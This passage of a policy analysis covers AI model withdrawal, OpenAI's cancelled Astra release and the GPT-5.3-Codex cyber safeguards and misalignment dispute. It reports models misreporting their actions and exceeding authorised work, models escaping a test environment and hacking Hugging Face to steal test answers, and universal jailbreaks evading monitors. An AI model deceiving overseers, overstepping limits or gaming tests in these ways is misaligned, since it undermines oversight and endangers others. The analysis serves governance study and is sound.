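Withdrawing a hosted model stops every use of it, including the harmless ones. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were shut down in June 2026, three days after their release, so few customers had probably built much on them. After a year, a homework app may have thousands of instructions tailored to one model, and a hospital may have spent months testing a product on a particular version. Neither can switch models without testing again, because the new model may handle the same instructions differently. When the US defence department decided to stop using Claude, it gave itself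 up to six months to do so.

Withdrawing a model can also reduce safety in places the developer doesn't see. Security teams that use the model to find holes in their own software lose access when attackers do. If a product uses the model to advise patients about their medication, an abrupt shutdown may do more harm than the fault that prompted it.

The developer loses money too, and the loss grows with the number of customers. This gives it a reason to decide that a filter can handle the next serious flaw. Sometimes a filter will be enough, but the company has to make that judgement when it has the most to lose from deciding otherwise.

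Developers can avoid some of this disruption. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend establishing in advance with downstream customers that the developer may apply these corrections. Customers who know a model could be withdrawn have a reason to keep a backup ready. Developers can also withdraw a model from one field at a time, and Anthropic already does something similar by falling back to older Claude models for flagged biology questions.

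The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress introduced in July 2026, takes a more forceful approach. It would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order this for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Developers of hosted models mostly have this ability already. The June shutdown showed that a government can already force a withdrawal within hours, using export controls designed for another purpose. A law could at least state what evidence officials need before ordering a withdrawal and how a company can return its model to service.

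### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Stopping a model is much easier before anyone depends on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

Rai, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, writes that in internal tests Astra behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, in some cases by not accurately disclosing what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the work it was authorised to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The model was, however, less prone to what the company calls laziness. This improvement and the faults may be connected, since an agent that tries harder to finish a job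 may also be more willing to exceed its instructions.

Customers lost an upgrade they had never used, but they could keep working with the existing GPT-6 models. A day later, Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, reported on a cheaper model from the same family. The timing was bad for OpenAI, because the announcement came just before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI kept most of its investment, because it planned to train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6.

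The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release, and it supports the company's claim that it sometimes holds models back. It is weaker evidence of what standard a model must meet for release, because OpenAI set that standard, ran the tests and described the results through its own head of safety. The company was also under unusual pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

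Because OpenAI never deployed Astra, SB 53 didn't require it to publish the test results. The faults also don't look like a critical safety incident, since they appeared in testing and nobody has reported any injury. A developer can keep using a cancelled model internally, and if OpenAI does so with Astra, any risk summary it sends to California will be confidential.

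## How the practices work together for hosted and downloadable models

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, and that rating led to most of OpenAI's safeguards against people using it to hack. Within a week, a watchdog group accused the company of ignoring another part of the framework and so breaking California's SB 53.

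### From a rating to safeguards

OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass its thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In the most realistic test, on simulated computer networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. The model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios that an outside firm, Irregular, used in its own testing.

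The rating required OpenAI to build safeguards before the release. Its staff first sorted cyber requests into categories. Low-risk requests have ordinary or educational uses. High-risk ones, such as complex exploits and large-scale scanning, could serve a defender or an attacker. Harmful actions include stealing data from someone else's system.

OpenAI used the same categories to train the model, build its monitor and choose accounts for human review. This may be the most useful connection between practices in the release. If the training team and the reviewers had used different definitions, the model could have helped with a request that later got the user banned.

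A penetration tester working on a hospital's patient portal would have met these safeguards in turn. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful actions and to answer high-risk requests as helpfully as it could without the riskiest details. A fast classifier picked out anything about cybersecurity and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which categorised it. If the tester's work looked high-risk, OpenAI could send their requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. To get GPT-5.3-Codex back, the tester had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to OpenAI's help page *Cyber Safety*.

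The monitor's flags also went into a record of each account's behaviour, and OpenAI could warn, restrict, suspend or ban users based on that record. Verified testers stayed under the same monitoring and could lose their access if they kept asking for harmful actions.

Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI also held back full API access, which would have let people automate the model at scale. For the eventual API launch, OpenAI planned to let customers attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it could act against one person misusing a product without cutting off its other users.

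### Where the layers depended on each other

On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 88.8% of the model's high-risk or harmful responses. But only 24.1% of the responses it flagged belonged in those categories, so harmless work could easily be sent to GPT-5.2.

The switch also caused avoidable problems for users. OpenAI initially applied many of its checks to whole accounts, so one wrongly flagged project could affect a programmer's other work. At first, OpenAI told users about the switch only in an early test version of its command-line tool. The company asked people to report false alarms and said it planned to check individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases.

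The monitor also had serious gaps. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all six test requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours, which worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests when its testers could try each one up to 200 times. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks its own testers had found, partly because the model had other safeguards around it.

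That reasoning is only partly convincing. The testers had been attacking the same monitor that OpenAI used to flag sessions for closer review, so an attacker who fooled it might also avoid a ban. OpenAI's threat investigators could still find the attacker in other ways, but the layers were less independent than they appear.

### The dispute over misalignment

These safeguards were mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said the "High" rating also required safeguards against misalignment, in which the model acts against its developer's intentions. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

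The disputed text is in a table of risks and safeguards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For "High" cyber capability, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning autonomy. The risks column mentions autonomy in a passage that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and warns that a model able to get round its sandbox or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk.

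In the system card, OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined "High" cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense because the safeguards are meant to address the risks in the next column, and the only risk there that clearly involves a misaligned model depends on autonomy. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to start from plausible routes to harm and choose safeguards for each one.

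The text fits the Midas Project's reading better, though. The safeguards column does state conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could have added one about autonomy. More importantly, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy in an appendix as one way to show that the risk from a misaligned model is under control, and says evaluations of long-range autonomy could demonstrate that lack. Low autonomy is therefore a way to meet the requirement and doesn't exempt a model from it.

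OpenAI could not easily have met the requirement that way. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluation of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, was not adequate for the kind of safeguards report the framework describes.

Long before the dispute, at least one reader had understood the framework as the Midas Project did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's side and reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the language unambiguous.

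OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It rated the model "High" because it could not rule out that the model could automate whole cyberattacks. That ability overlaps a great deal with long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. Yet for autonomy, OpenAI relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. US government testers had seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, while Irregular's scenarios provided evidence against autonomy. Because the evidence was mixed, OpenAI should have applied the same caution to autonomy as it did to the "High" rating.

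The complaint was about whether OpenAI had followed its own published rule, and it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was misaligned. OpenAI said its monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. The evaluation group Apollo Research found little covert deception, though it also found that the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by changing the rule before the release instead of explaining it in the release document.

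### Whether California acted

In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action on the complaint had followed by early December. The state did pursue OpenAI over a later incident in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices,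 rather than a breach of SB 53. California has therefore not settled how to read a company's framework when its wording is disputed.

The July incident shows that the risk in OpenAI's table was real, though it does not prove that the February model had long-range autonomy, because different models were involved. The models in the July incident had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked "where are the safeguards now", as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*. Even if OpenAI was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, its reason for leaving out the safeguards had stopped applying within about five months.

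A similar complaint might be harder to bring now. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address SB 53 and the EU Code, but kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. If California enforces only the new document, OpenAI could break a promise made only in the older one without violating SB 53. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for a similar split, in which the detailed policy is voluntary and the legally binding one is vague.

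### How mistakes should improve the safeguards

Bans, flaw reports and incidents give a developer evidence that it didn't have when it wrote the system card. The table gives examples of what the developer should do with that evidence.

| Event | Classifiers and monitoring | Use policy | Next system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer bans a user who split an attack into harmless-looking steps | Add the whole sequence to the training and test data | Usually no change, because the attack already broke the rules | Report how often the monitor catches attacks split up this way |
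| A researcher reports a prompt that defeats the monitor | Block the technique and measure new false alarms | Clarify the rules if the researcher couldn't tell whether the test was allowed | State whether the repair works on the new model |
| An agent escapes from a test environment | Monitor any similar activity that was not covered | Add rules for customers' agents if they could do the same | Correct earlier claims about containment |

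Some of this already happens. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor partly on jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. A second group of testers then found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't, and OpenAI planned to use these to improve it. Anthropic also created a new classifier in direct response to the flaw Amazon found in June.

Developers can also use the problems they find to improve the tests behind a system card. During the GPT-5.2-Codex release, OpenAI found and repaired an unintended weakness in one of its simulated networks. GPT-5.2-Codex had passed the original scenario, but GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired version. A reader who didn't know about the repair might think the newer model was worse at the task.

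The Hugging Face incident led to the largest documented changes. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, and extended its monitoring. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it was false. The added monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

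OpenAI was also more cautious with its next major model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that on 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability. It began monitoring all agentic use of Astra for misalignment and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This time it did not wait for separate proof of long-range autonomy. The company confirmed the "Critical" rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

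The framework has been slower to change. In February OpenAI promised to clarify the disputed wording in a future version, and in mid-August it still described a revision as future work.

Bans are the least publicly documented of these practices. Google and others say they use what they learn from banned accounts to strengthen their classifiers, but they rarely publish before-and-after measurements. A system card could include these without helping attackers, for example by giving the monitor's catch rate on confirmed misuse from the previous six months.

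### What changes when people can download the model

If OpenAI had instead published the weights of GPT-5.3-Codex, its framework would still have applied. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and suggests that testers fine-tune such a model to find out what an attacker could get from it. OpenAI would therefore still have rated the model, but the testing would have been more demanding.

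Most of the safeguards would not carry over to a downloadable model. The framework describes three ways to show that misuse is under control: the model resists harmful requests, monitoring catches the people who get through, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights removes monitoring and access limits for anyone who runs a private copy. It also weakens the model's resistance, because an attacker can train away the refusals. OpenAI tolerated six universal jailbreaks mainly because of the depth of its other safeguards, and that reason would disappear as well.

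Other organisations could take over some of the work.

| Step | What the developer can still do | Who else could help | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Publish one with the weights | A repository can require one and link it to altered versions | Copies shared elsewhere |
| Refusal training | Complete it before release | A downstream developer can keep or strengthen it | Users who remove it |
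| Monitoring and routing | Run them on its own service | Cloud hosts and downstream developers can run their own | Private machines |
| Vetted access | Limit access before publishing the weights | Repositories can screen downloads; cloud hosts can verify customers | People who get a copy from someone else |
| Bans | Close accounts on its own service | Cloud hosts can close accounts; repositories can remove altered models | Copies already downloaded |
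| Flaw reports | Accept them and fix the next version | Repositories can post warnings; downstream developers can add filters | Old versions still in use |

A cloud host is the closest substitute for the original developer because it can see the requests. It could even use tools similar to OpenAI's, because OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier to which it compares its own reasoning monitor. But customers who dislike one host's checks can move the same model to another. A repository such as Hugging Face can see only who downloads a model, not what they do with it. The maker of a medical app knows its users well enough to write suitable rules, but a criminal who runs the model alone has no reason to add any.

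Making a model downloadable weakens feedback most. Without logs, the developer may never learn that someone used its model in an attack, so it can't add the attack to a classifier's test data. California's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it may never start. The Partnership on AI suggests that developers of specialised open models tell their partners about significant incidents and consider ending support for a faulty model. These steps would warn responsible users but do little to stop others from using the model.

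### What popular open-weight models disclose

Documents matter more for a downloaded model because its developer can do little once people have it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What the model came with | Models | Share |
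|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Almost every model had a card, but the content was uneven. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words connected with particular risks and found terms about information security for 288 models and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256. These counts probably overstate how well the cards cover those risks, because a developer can mention a danger without having tested for it. Many safety sections contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed.

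The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the model cards covered, while the developer's identity mattered much more. User demand has apparently not pushed developers to document risks better.

Counting Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, would raise the share of models with use policies to about 40%. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for them, but the researchers excluded it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. The exclusion is reasonable, since people can hardly agree to rules they have no reason to know about. Another problem is that 61.4% of all the models used permissive licences, which leave little room for restrictions on use.

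Developers also rarely disclosed which other models had influenced theirs, for instance by generating training data. That makes flaw reports harder to pass on. If a researcher finds a dangerous weakness in one model, the developers of models it influenced may not know to check for it.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that covers a model's ancestry and known failures, and a licence that includes the use policy. They also want repositories to make users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, accept reports of misuse, and restrict or remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. A repository could introduce most of these measures without a new law. The measures would help honest developers choose and configure a model, but someone planning an attack could click through the warning and keep the downloaded file.

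### The case for releasing weights

The main safety benefit of open release is outside scrutiny. Researchers with the weights can study how a model works internally, repeat a test on the same version and publish the result without the developer's permission. They also don't risk losing an account for trying to break the safeguards. If the weights had been public during the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, any well-equipped laboratory could have run its own tests of long-range autonomy. But it could not have learned from the weights how OpenAI monitored the model internally, so part of the complaint would still have depended on the company's account.

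Open models also help defenders. An independent bug hunter who can't get into a trusted access programme could use one, and a hospital could use one to search its own software for flaws without sending confidential code to anyone. Neither would lose the model if a developer or government shut down a server, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have made a related argument about AI in general. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, they write that a safer future is one in which "power is broadly distributed", so that more people can help society withstand AI's dangers. They compare this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belts. The comparison supports wide access better than publishing weights, because a government can recall faulty cars and take away dangerous drivers' licences but can't recall published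 weights.

These benefits probably don't justify immediately releasing the weights of the first model to reach "High" in cybersecurity. A developer can get much of the same scrutiny by giving independent laboratories a version without safeguards and letting them publish what they find. Once equally capable weights are freely available elsewhere, withholding a model's weights mostly deprives researchers and defenders of them.
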